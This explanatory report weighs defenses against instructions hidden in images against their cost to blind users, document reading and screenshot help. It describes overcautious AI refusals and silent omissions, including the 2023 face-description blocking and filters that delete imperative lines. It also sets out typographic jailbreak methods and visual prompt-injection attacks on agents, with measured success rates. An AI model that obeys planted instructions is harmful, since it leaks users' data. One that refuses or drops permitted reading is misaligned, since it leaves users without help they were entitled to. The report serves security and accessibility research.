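# What defenses against instructions hidden in images cost blind users, document work and screenshot help

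## Text in images, the threats it carries and the defenses against it

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People give these models photographs of pill bottles and street signs, scanned contracts, and screenshots of error messages, often because they want the model to read the words in them. Embedded text is any text that appears inside an image.

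Text in an image can also steer the model. Someone can print a command on a poster or add one to a product photo, and a model that reads the command may carry it out. Developers have responded by training models to distrust text in images and by adding filters that block or delete it. But blind and low-vision people, document software and people who share screenshots of problems also send models images containing text, and these uses depend on the model reading all of it.

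### How a model takes in a picture of words

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes how language models that accept images are usually built. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a connector converts these into the numerical space that the language model uses for typed words. The language model then generates an answer from the converted picture and the user's typed message.

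The letters on a photographed page reach the language model as patterns in the embeddings, never as characters, so the model can read them without a transcript. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) examines where in the model this reading happens. It compares the internal activity of five fairly small models, layer by layer, on photographs with the text intact and with the text painted out. In the Qwen3-VL models, which feed image information into several layers, reading text in everyday scenes depended mostly on layers near the middle of the network. In Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, which feed it all in at the start, early layers mattered most, though the exact layer varied by dataset.

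An OCR (optical character recognition) program converts the text in an image into digital characters. Traditional OCR programs work character by character, and Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* that they contain no language model that could overrule the marks on the page. The recognition task also limits the length and alphabet of their output. When Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared OCR programs with vision-language models on old Greek and Arabic books in *Reading or Guessing?*, only the vision-language models repeated text endlessly or put Latin letters into Arabic lines. However, Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, made more character errors than most of the vision-language models in both languages.

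The difference also matters for security, because running an OCR program first gives a developer a string of characters to inspect, or to label as a quotation from the image, before any language model receives it. A vision-language model receives the picture and the request together, and pixels contain no record of who put them there, as Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) stress in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*. A separate transcript is not enough by itself, however. Chang and colleagues found that some planted phrases still worked as typed injections after transcription.

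### Three threats

Researchers use "typographic attack" loosely for several things that differ in who is attacking whom.

In a typographic jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who puts a request that the model would refuse as typed text into an image. Gong and colleagues reword a forbidden question as a heading, such as "Steps to manufacture illegal drugs", and render it as a picture above three empty numbered items. They then add a bland typed message asking the model to fill in the list. This worked in most attempts on the open models they tried. They attribute the result to safety training that covers only typed text, while the picture's embeddings still carry the meaning of the words. If the user is malicious, the harm falls on society. The user can also be harmed, and Gong and colleagues give the example of someone who presses a model for guidance on a crucial decision without considering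 that it may mislead them.

*Prompt injection* is input that overrides the instructions a model is supposed to follow. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes a direct form, typed into the prompt, from an indirect form, placed in outside material such as a web page. In visual prompt injection, a third party puts the instruction in an image or on a screen to redirect a model that is working for someone else. *SnapGuard* (2026), which concerns agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots, gives as plausible attackers a seller who uploads a doctored product picture to a shopping platform and the owner of a malicious website. The user is the victim, and may lose a password or have an agent click a harmful link. Gong and colleagues call the relation between typed and embedded text in such attacks a "power struggle"; in a jailbreak, both texts serve the same goal.

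A misleading-text attack adds false words to an image, such as a sticker with the wrong name on a jar, so that the model misreports what the image shows. The words contain no command, and the person harmed is whoever relies on the description. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) found that the meaning of the added words caused the errors. Blurring the words, rotating them or changing the font helped only a little, while changing or removing their meaning brought accuracy nearly back to normal. The paper also found that added words mislead mainly when they are relevant to the question. This complicates any defense, because people asking honest questions also need the words that are relevant to them.

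Refusing makes sense when the user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak, because it denies them what they asked for. But a user who has photographed text that someone else planted is the victim, and refusing leaves them without help. The image alone does not show which kind of user sent it.

### Reading and obeying

Suppose a blind woman photographs a letter and asks a model what it says. One line is "call this number today". She needs to hear that line and the number. A filter that searches for imperatives will find the line, even though it is addressed to her and not to the model.

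Reading embedded text means reporting or using what it says, while obeying it means treating it as a command to the model. Suppose a blind user asks a model to read a letter that includes an instruction to call a phone number. The model should read the line aloud, but if it has access to her phone and dials the number without being asked, it has obeyed an instruction from a stranger. If the letter is a scam, she needs the exact wording even more, because it would help her or someone she trusts recognize the scam.

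Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside models, has begun to make a similar distinction. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) separates text reading, the ability to recognize words, from text influence, the way those words change the reasoning that follows. Influence includes more than obeying instructions. For example, if the woman asks whom to contact about the letter, the number on the page should influence the answer.

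The distinction is harder to apply in some cases. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign with the words "TURN RIGHT". It may guide a self-driving car around a roadblock, belong to a car park that has nothing to do with the journey, or be a trap that sends the car off a cliff. A car would be dangerous if it ignored every sign or followed every sign. The roadblock sign is worth acting on because it gives information that helps the passenger arrive safely, as the passenger wants, and not because the sign itself has any authority.

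The distinction also doesn't deal with all three threats; it fits visual prompt injection best. A misleading label can fool even a model that obeys no instructions in the image, so "the label says decaf" is a safer answer than "this is decaf". In a jailbreak, the user's typed message asks the model to act on the words in the picture, so the command does come from the user. The sensible test there is whether the model would have answered the same request in typed form. Transcribing the heading about drugs tells the user nothing new, but filling in the list might.

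### Where suspicion can enter a system

A developer can put a detector in front of the model, a separate program (often another AI model) that blocks images it classes as attacks. *SnapGuard* is a lightweight detector for screenshots. Gong and colleagues tried a simpler kind, an OCR tool that extracts the words for checking. How much useful content a detector blocks depends on what it counts as an attack. Chang and colleagues tested a filter that treated any embedded instruction or warning as hostile, and it blocked every useful notice along with the planted commands. Such a filter would also block a letter containing an instruction or warning.

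Deletion and editing defenses change the image and then let it through. A deletion defense finds the suspicious words and paints over them, but Lu and colleagues warn that this can remove the text that holds the answer. Their own method replaces the words instead. It makes two copies of the image with different, irrelevant words in the suspicious places, and asks the model the user's question about each copy. If the two answers agree, the method uses that answer. If they disagree, it uses the answer for the original image, because a question that depends on the text should get inconsistent answers when the words differ. For the letter, this fallback would let the model answer from the original sentence.

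A warning about text in images is easier to add because it requires no retraining. The developer puts it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Gong and colleagues tried such a warning against their jailbreak without success. These warnings are also vague. "Ignore instructions in images" could mean "do not dial the number" or "leave out the line about dialing the number", and whether the woman with the letter gets its full text depends on which interpretation the model has learned.

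Refusal training adjusts the model itself, using examples in which the right response is to decline. Gong and colleagues call for safety training that covers pictures and typed text together, because training on typed text alone left the gap they exploited. But a model may learn to refuse any picture that is full of words and includes an imperative, such as a picture of a letter, instead of learning to recognize harm.

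Researchers can also suppress a model's ability to read by intervening in its internals. Steinberg and Gal did this by subtracting the internal signal associated with text, but in some models this damaged other skills. InternVL's score on a spatial reasoning test fell from 69.2% to 25.0%. Steinberg and Gal present the method as a diagnostic tool. If it were used as a defense, the model would be unable to read a letter for someone who asked it to.

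The remaining option is to let the model read everything but limit what it may do afterwards. An assistant could read out "call this number today" and still need the woman's consent before it dials. Chang and colleagues build a more elaborate version, in which one model call extracts the embedded text, another judges whether it is a legitimate constraint or a distraction, and a third plans the action. The judging step can discard a useful notice by mistake, which a simple consent rule would not do. Limits on action do little against a jailbreak or a misleading label, because the answer itself causes the harm.

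### What the cost looks like to the user

A false alarm occurs when a detector marks a harmless image as an attack. The user sees only the result, usually a refusal or a missing passage. Listing both the false alarm and its result among a defense's drawbacks would count the same event twice.

When a system refuses a harmless request, known as a false refusal, the user at least knows it. A blind user who asked to hear a letter can turn to another app or a neighbor. Users also notice delays, and Chang and colleagues' design needs three model calls where an unprotected system needs one. Slow or empty responses can lead blind users to judge a system inaccurate even when the underlying model works properly, according to research that *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) reviews. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for answers given to blind users, counts irrelevant content as a failure because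 it makes the user listen longer, and a stock caution before every reading could easily count as irrelevant.

Altered wording is harder to catch, and harder to attribute to a defense, because models also alter text without one. Lee and colleagues rendered pages with about 5% of the characters changed and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. Vision-language models sometimes corrected a typo such as "prbolem" to "problem". Of the errors that one document-reading model, olmOCR-2-7B, made on scrambled English words, 59% restored the normal spelling. The figure was zero for the two traditional OCR programs and for Gemini-3-Flash, so not every model does this. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, links such errors to models that rely on linguistic context when the scan is poor, and notes that the false text reads as certain. A changed word can alter the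 legal meaning of a contract, and a misspelled bank name may be the only clue that a letter is a scam. Since some models make these errors anyway, a fair test of a defense compares the same model's transcripts with the defense on and off.

In a silent omission, the system leaves out text without indicating that it did. Privacy filters are a close parallel. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a blind user who photographs a financial statement to get the customer service number. A filter that masks the whole statement hides that number along with the account number. The paper's alternative masks only high-risk details and kept 26% more of the image content.

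Silent omission is the hardest of these problems for a blind person to notice because of how blind people catch errors. In interviews for *Misfitting With AI* (2024), 26 blind and low-vision people said they try an app first on things they already know, handle the object or shake the can, ask a sighted person, or run a second app over the same page. They also often correct errors from context. One participant who hears "dot corn" at the end of a web address knows it should be "dot com". Another had never heard of Heetos and concluded that the bag held Cheetos.

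Blind users mostly start checking a description when something in it sounds wrong. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) identifies incongruent details and inconsistencies between descriptions as the cues that raise suspicion. When a filter deletes "call this number today" from a letter, the rest still reads normally, so a blind reader gets no such cue, while a sighted reader would see the line on the page. Repeating the request may not help the blind reader, since the same filter will probably remove the same sentence, and a second app would help only if she had some reason to open it.

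People often miss even the errors that leave a trace. *It's trained by non-disabled people* cites a study of a prototype food recognizer in which blind and low-vision participants identified only half of the errors, despite repeated attempts. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) cites earlier evidence that blind users tend to trust automatic captions too much, including nonsensical ones. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) links undetected errors to a belief that AI tools are more authoritative than they are.

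One participant in *Misfitting With AI* noticed that the app Seeing AI had read out the questions on a form without mentioning the blanks for the answers. The participant presumably knew what forms usually contain, but that kind of knowledge wouldn't reveal an omission in a letter from a stranger.

In 2021 interviews, published in 2022, Alharbi, Brewer and Schoenebeck asked 20 blind and low-vision people about software that would automatically blur or mask private details in their pictures. The participants rejected much of the automation and wanted to choose for themselves what to hide. Confirming what the software had hidden was also a problem. A security filter that deletes text raises the same problem, and the user may not even know the filter exists. If the filter announced that it had left out a sentence, the woman with the letter would still lack the sentence, but she would know to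 ask someone else for it.

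## How often instructions in images succeed

A filter that sometimes makes a blind reader miss a sentence may still be worth having if it stops enough attacks. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. A defense's benefit is how much it lowers that rate. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, its task and the number of tries the attacker gets.

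### The first jailbreak tests

Gong and colleagues released their jailbreak study in 2023 and published it at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2025. They used GPT-4 to write 500 questions on ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. They then gave each question to six open models, once as typed text and once as a picture, and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts produced a prohibited answer. On average, the models gave prohibited answers to 44.8% of the questions when they were typed and 82.5% when they were shown as pictures, so using pictures raised the success rate by about 38 percentage points.

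The gain varied widely. A version of the model MiniGPT4 that used Llama 2, a language model with strict safety training, went from 23.8% to 82.6%. Another version, whose language model had little safety training to get around, went from 83.4% to 85.2%. CogVLM rose from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its low starting point is misleading because it handled questions without a picture poorly, often replying that the image contained no such information.

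Some of the successes are also less alarming than others. Three of the ten topics cover requests for expert advice, such as health questions, and the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT4 answered about two thirds of those even when they were typed. A person who photographs a lab report and asks what it means could be asking a similar question. A defense that blocked every such question would score well on this test but would also block people with good reasons to ask.

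Gong and colleagues then tried three defenses. An OCR program detected the text in 89% of the pictures, but a language model that judged the extracted words called only 40% of them harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool only 30%, so the check failed mostly at judging the words. A developer could catch more attacks by lowering the threshold for calling text harmful, but this would also block more harmless pictures. Gong and colleagues also made the text harder for OCR programs to detect, which lowered the attack's success rate by only 4 to 12 percentage points on three models. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can also switch the check off.

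Gong and colleagues' system-prompt warning lowered the success rate from 90% to 80% on one model and from 82% to 64% on another, but left it at 92% on a third. The third defense, random noise over the picture, did even less, with drops of zero, four and six points. They also measured how the noise affected harmless use, which few attack studies of the time did. On 30 ordinary questions per model, the three models' combined score fell from 65 correct answers out of 90 to 60. Accuracy therefore fell by more than five percentage points, while attack success fell by an average of about three, but the samples are too small to tell whether the true loss in accuracy exceeds the reduction in attacks.

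OpenAI had already added an OCR check to GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model that accepted images, and the original attack succeeded on only 34% of a 50-question sample. Gong and colleagues changed the attack to get past the check, and the rate rose to 70%. These models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current ones, but the increase still matters because it came from changing only the attack.

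### Agents that act on what they see

Visual prompt injection became a more serious worry once models could click and type. Browser-use agents operate a web browser for the user, while computer-use agents control the whole computer, including files and commands. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested both kinds on 306 cases set in imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email inbox.

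In each case the user gives the agent a harmless task, such as buying the cheapest glasses, and the page contains an attacker's instruction to do something else. In one case, the attacker tells the agent to find a file with bank details and copy them into a form. Just over half of the cases combine a leak of private data with an unauthorized action, such as deleting a file. Three language models voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it, and their verdicts on completion matched human judgments 95% of the time. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task, averaged over three runs.

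| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (computer use) | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (computer use) | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5 (browser use) | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o (browser use) | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (browser use) | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
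| Gemini 2.5 Pro (browser use) | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (browser use) | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (browser use) | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The first two rows are the better guide to instructions in images because those computer-use agents worked from screenshots. The browser-use agents could also read the attacker's words as ordinary typed text in the page's underlying code, and models obey typed instructions more readily than pictured ones. The high browser-use rates therefore don't measure the effect of text in images alone.

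Cao and colleagues credit the computer-use agents' lower rates of completing attacks to Anthropic's defenses, which combine training against injected instructions with an extra protective layer in the software. The defenses probably explain part of the difference, but the gap between the two groups of agents doesn't measure their effect, because the groups also faced different test cases. On Messenger, the order reverses for Sonnet 3.7, which completed 46.2% of the attacks with the defenses and 16.7% without them.

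Some attacks failed only because the agent lacked the skill to finish the attacker's task. On the Amazon pages, Sonnet 3.7 as a computer-use agent attempted the task in 47.8% of cases and finished it in 31.7%. A more capable agent that attempted the task equally often would have finished it more often.

Sonnet 3.5 identified the instruction as an attack in about two thirds of the BBC cases, where it appeared in a pop-up that looked out of place. But in the email cases, both Sonnet models did so less than 16% of the time. Emails contain many legitimate requests, as do the letters, forms and notices that blind people most often need a model to read in full.

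The user's task mattered even more. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when replying to emails, but in only 16.67% when summarizing them. Cao and colleagues explain that replying already involves writing and sending messages, so the attacker's request fits in. Reading a letter aloud is much closer to summarizing than to replying. The highest rates therefore come from tasks unlike most requests for a description, and a developer who applies the same suspicion to both will restrict blind users' access just as much for a smaller security benefit.

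Cao and colleagues also added a warning to the system prompts of four agents. The warning lowered the rates for some combinations of agent and website and raised them for others, with no clear effect overall. They note that people can usually spot these attacks, and that the danger comes from giving an agent a task and not watching it. A blind user who relies on the agent to describe the screen may miss the attack even while paying attention.

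### Safeguards on and off

The clearest way to measure a defense's benefit is to test the same model with and without it. Few developers publish the results of such tests. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic was the only AI developer to publish rates broken down this way.

The comparison most favorable to safeguards comes from Anthropic's account of its Chrome extension, which lets Claude operate a web browser. Anthropic tested it with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards therefore gave users very little protection in return for any pages they blocked or delayed. Anthropic cautions that even a 1% success rate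 is a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune.

Results were much worse for Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in 98% of cases within about 20 attempts, so some test situations must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

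Newer models do better on their own. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, a result still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which collected 1,804 attacks from public competitions and sorted them into 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but with Anthropic's general misuse filters on.

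Fable 5.1 was still most vulnerable in computer use. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 4.1% of computer-use tests, compared with 0.3% of coding tests and none of the tests of other tools. Even in computer use, a filter has far fewer successful attacks to prevent than it had on Opus 4.6. The better a model resists attacks on its own, the less benefit a filter can add to justify its false alarms. The same filter could prevent many more attacks on the models with attack success rates between 24% and 53%.

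Anthropic describes two kinds of added safeguard in its products. One flags incoming content that looks like an injected instruction, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Only the first could affect text that a user wants to hear. The drop from 8.0% to 1.4% is for the improved safeguards combined, so it doesn't measure how much protection would remain if the model could read everything and the system restricted only its actions.

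### Demonstrations and real attacks

*Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, July 2026) reports on security research in which a harmless-looking image file could get AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. PNG is one of the most common image formats, and developers often share PNG files. The researchers played the attacker in this demonstration, which showed that the attack is possible on the tools they tried.

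Criminals have used hidden instructions too, but the best-documented case involves text. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analyzed in October. The emails carried a dangerous attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant might present it as legitimate or urgent in its inbox summary. Barracuda also describes an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a fake "priority action" that changed a supplier's payment details. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was.

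A filter for text in images would not have stopped these emails, but they show that an assistant can cause harm without clicking anything. VPI-Bench counts an attack on a summarizing agent as attempted only if the agent starts on the attacker's task, such as sending a message. In the phishing campaign, the attacker's aim was to produce a false summary.

### From test rates to everyday risk

Every percentage above describes what happens after a model meets an attack, and none gives the share of ordinary photographs, documents and screenshots that contain one. The improved browser safeguards prevented 66 successes per thousand attacks. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack, a figure chosen only for illustration, the safeguards would prevent 66 successes in ten million pages, and any false alarms would come from the other 9,999,000. If attacks were a hundred times as common, the safeguards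 would prevent 6,600 successes in the same number of pages. Attacks could be far rarer in the letters and pill bottles that a blind person photographs at home than on web pages, because the attacker would have to get the words onto a physical object.

Success rates measured on a fixed collection of attacks can also become outdated quickly. In July, according to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give a "false sense of security", and for some of its tests it uses attackers that adapt as they go. Those tests may overstate the risk, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

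An attacker who writes to many people at once doesn't need to try any of them twice. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which would compromise every assistant that obeyed it. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every attack works once in a thousand tries, or that one attack in a thousand works almost every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds that attack can send it to everybody.

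## What surveys and interviews show about blind and low-vision users

How much a defense harms blind and low-vision (BLV) people depends on how often they ask AI to read for them and what they can do when it fails. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless image in a hundred would hardly affect someone who photographs a sign once a month, but someone who photographs ten things a day would run into it about three times a month, perhaps while trying to read a medicine label.

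### The American Foundation for the Blind's survey

In 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind, a nonprofit, surveyed 1,735 people, of whom 1,070 had disabilities. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyze the answers about tools for visual description, which includes describing pictures and reading printed text aloud. They excluded people who skipped the later questions or did not use such tools, which left 622 users. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision, 168 were sighted people with other disabilities and 164 had no disability.

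The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) reports that blind and low-vision users most often used visual description tools to read text (93%), followed by describing photos (78%) and working out details such as what is in a can (76%). Among sighted users, 60% used the tools to read text. Visual description was used at least once a day by 51% of blind and low-vision users, compared with 9% of sighted users. Everyone in the sample already used some form of AI and lived in the United States, so these percentages don't describe blind people in general.

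Mistakes had hurt 61 of the BLV users, or 21%, compared with 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that BLV users are hurt more often because they can't check the picture and because they more often use the tools for medical or financial matters. Frequency of use probably contributes too, since a daily user encounters more mistakes than a monthly one. The 21% leaves out those who never learned of the mistake that hurt them.

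One participant photographed a tube of skin medication and asked for the directions. The AI's answer was to chew four tablets twice a day. The participant spotted the error because the tube contained no tablets, but the same answer about a bottle of pills could have sounded right. Another participant used AI to read and complete tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, the software that speaks the text on a screen. A human helper then caught errors that would have caused serious filing mistakes.

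Medicine labels and tax forms consist largely of commands, such as "apply twice daily" or "attach a copy of this form". A filter that deleted commands from images would remove the lines these two people had asked for. As far as the participants' accounts show, no such filter caused either error. But the errors do show that a lot can depend on a single line, and that users already need other people's help to catch bad readings.

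### Private documents

A blind person can often ask a sighted person to read something instead, but that person then learns what it says. Hanuschock and Silverman asked all the visual description users whether they would prefer an AI tool or a human reader for sensitive documents. If the tool neither saved nor shared the images, 60% preferred it. If it shared them with a technology company, the figure fell to 17% of disabled users and 28% of others. A security filter that sends each picture to an outside company could therefore drive away some of the people it protects, even if it never blocks anything.

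*Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) reports the reasons, based on interviews with 21 blind and low-vision people in the United States. One participant reads tax documents with AI at night because she doesn't want to show them to a volunteer or wake her family. Others use it for bank statements, prescription labels and utility bills. One used it to read a pregnancy test. The app reported a positive result several times before further photos gave a negative one, but the participant still valued not having to ask anyone.

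Some participants preferred human help with sensitive documents. One keeps medical records away from AI and goes to family or to Aira, a service whose trained agents work under confidentiality agreements. Another would rather show a credit card to a vetted volunteer. An AI tool's refusal to read these documents hardly affects people who would never have given them to it. It does much more harm to someone who chose AI to keep private information from the people available to help.

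Mail is especially hard for a filter to handle. One of Sharma and colleagues' participants uses AI on junk mail to find out whether a card is an advertisement or something from her bank. She is doing her own security check, so she needs the AI to include the suspicious sentences too.

### Two weeks of photographs and questions

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to use for two weeks between October and December 2024. The app described each photo in a sentence and let the user ask follow-up questions. The researchers collected 551 uses and checked the descriptions and answers against the photos, so unlike a survey, the study didn't rely only on what people remembered and noticed.

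About 92% of the first descriptions contained no invented details. But of 549 follow-up questions that the pictures could answer, the app answered only 57% correctly and in full, and 22% of its answers contained false information. Questions about text were the most common and had the highest error rate. Of these 156 questions, the app gave correct or partly correct answers to 64, included something false in its answers to 54, and declined to answer 28. The other ten got an irrelevant reply or none.

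Many of the false answers were hard to notice. The app gave wrong cooking times and addresses, and could confuse a 100 mg dose with a 200 mg one. Participants still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. All of them had used such apps before, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the answers alone, so the study can't show how beginners would fare or what people risk without such a warning.

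The participants' ordinary requests for help also involved screens, notices and instructions, which a security filter might treat as suspicious. Eight of the 20 participants used the app to describe their computer screens when a screen reader failed. One photographed a bulletin board at work, and the app recognized flyers and notices but couldn't read them from that distance. Another asked about the cooking instructions on a turkey.

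For *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 users of Be My AI, a feature of the app Be My Eyes in which a vision-language model describes photos and answers questions about them. Participants used it for tasks such as finding dropped earbuds, matching clothes and examining text. Several had trouble with thermostats because the app described the device on the wall without giving the current setting. One participant learned that her photo was blurry and that she should put the label in the frame, but she didn't know how. Eight of the 14 turned to human assistants for help aiming the camera.

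Layout also causes errors. In the interviews for *Misfitting With AI*, one participant said that Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind users, read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1 when the date was January 10. Another tried to follow the recipe on a brownie box and heard lines of the recipe mixed with nutrition information.

Correcting a bad answer takes time. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI. Most succeeded, but they took three turns on average and as many as 21, and the replies were more than ten times as long as what the users typed or dictated.

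### Checking an answer without seeing the image

People's own knowledge is often their best check on a description. One of Xie and colleagues' participants recognized that Be My AI had invented objects beside her dogs because she knew the room. Another was told that something was behind her, searched for it, found nothing and then asked a sighted person, who confirmed that nothing was there. In the diary study, a man asked whether his cheese had blue mold. The app told him it didn't, but a friend standing nearby saw that it did.

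Using another mode or device can also help. When Seeing AI's document mode reported that it detected no image, a participant in *Misfitting With AI* switched to the app's short-text mode, which read the page. Another scans college letters with both the app and a portable scanner.

People may check a tool less as they come to trust it. One participant in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers after repeatedly finding them accurate. If a filter altered one letter in a thousand, the change would usually come after many accurate readings, when the user had the least reason to check.

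### The 2023 dispute over faces

A safety rule has already taken visual information away from blind users. In September 2023, people testing Be My AI before its release noticed almost immediately that it had stopped describing many photos containing people. They compared experiences in the comments on AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast page on a site for blind users of Apple products. One tester sent a picture of a graduation ceremony and got a warning about potentially sensitive content. Another complained that the app was inconsistent because it had described a framed photo of Michael Jackson and several of his own photos but blocked similar ones.

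The testers disagreed about what to do. One argued that blind people should have access to anything a sighted person can see, including adult material. Another replied that OpenAI had to follow privacy law, whatever users wanted. A third proposed that OpenAI lift the restriction for requests from Be My Eyes but keep it for other requests to the same model.

Be My Eyes responded on September 18 in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It attributed the change to OpenAI, whose system might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions because of "legitimate privacy considerations". It said both companies had to follow a growing patchwork of national and international laws. Be My Eyes considered identifying people legally difficult, but it wanted to restore descriptions of faces. It agreed with testers that without these descriptions, blind people had trouble checking their own appearance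 and enjoying family photos.

Blind users regained access to descriptions of people unevenly. By the time Xie and colleagues did their interviews, Be My AI was describing people's hair, expressions and apparent ethnicity, and one participant had enjoyed hearing what a friend looked like. But in the diary study, GPT-4o still declined most requests to describe people in late 2024. The researchers don't mention any special arrangement between that study's app and OpenAI. Around the same time, one of Sharma and colleagues' participants complained that overcautious descriptions reduced a photo of friends to "two people".

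A defense against visual prompt injection mainly protects the user, who can decide for herself whether to hear a suspicious sentence. Giving her that choice is easier to justify than it would be with the face rule, which protected people in photographs who had not agreed to anything. Hanuschock and Silverman's report recommends that developers not censor visual descriptions without the user's consent. That would still allow a filter the user had chosen.

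The testers could also protest because they could tell that something was missing. They got placeholders, warnings and descriptions without faces, which they could compare with the previous week's descriptions. If a letter were read aloud with one sentence left out, they would have much less to compare it with.

### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs are tests that websites use to block automated programs, often by asking visitors to type distorted letters or choose pictures. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* explains that reading distorted characters in a picture is the kind of task blind people are least able to perform. Screen-reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web in a 2023–24 survey by the accessibility organization WebAIM, according to Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025).

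Websites often offer a spoken version of a visual CAPTCHA, but many blind people can't solve that either. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) cites a test in which blind users solved a popular audio CAPTCHA about 46% of the time and needed more than a minute on average. That test had only six blind participants, according to *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), but a larger experiment with 89 blind people and several kinds of CAPTCHA found a similar success rate of 43%. Blind users did much better when a CAPTCHA required them to recognize everyday sounds, such as a crying baby, succeeding more than 90% of the time.

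Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested seven widely used audio designs on 63 people, 36 of them visually impaired. The average first-attempt success rate was 61.9%, and for Google's design it was 23.3%. Three people tried each recording, and these rates count only the result of the person who needed the most attempts. If each listener had a 62% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, all three would do so only about 24% of the time, so individuals may have done considerably better on Google's design than the published figure suggests. The results don't separate visually impaired participants from sighted ones.

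Different AI systems solved between 70% and 97% of the same Google recordings. A security measure can therefore keep burdening blind people after it stops working well against its target. The same could happen with a filter for text in images if attackers learned to disguise their instructions while ordinary letters and labels still triggered the filter.

A blind person could now ask an AI assistant to read a visual CAPTCHA. None of these works records how assistants respond, so the published success rates apply only to people working without an assistant. Deciding whether to answer resembles the decision in a typographic jailbreak, since a person running a bot could send the same picture with the same request. Any harm from answering would fall on the website, while a refusal could stop a blind user from opening an account or buying a ticket.

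### Why blind users may need more protection

Someone who can't see an image has fewer ways to notice false or malicious text that an attacker has put in it. A sighted person may spot a sticker that doesn't belong on a jar or a pop-up in the wrong typeface, but a blind person who hears only the words hears them in the same voice as the genuine text. By this argument, removing a defense to improve access would leave the people who depend most on the model with the least protection.

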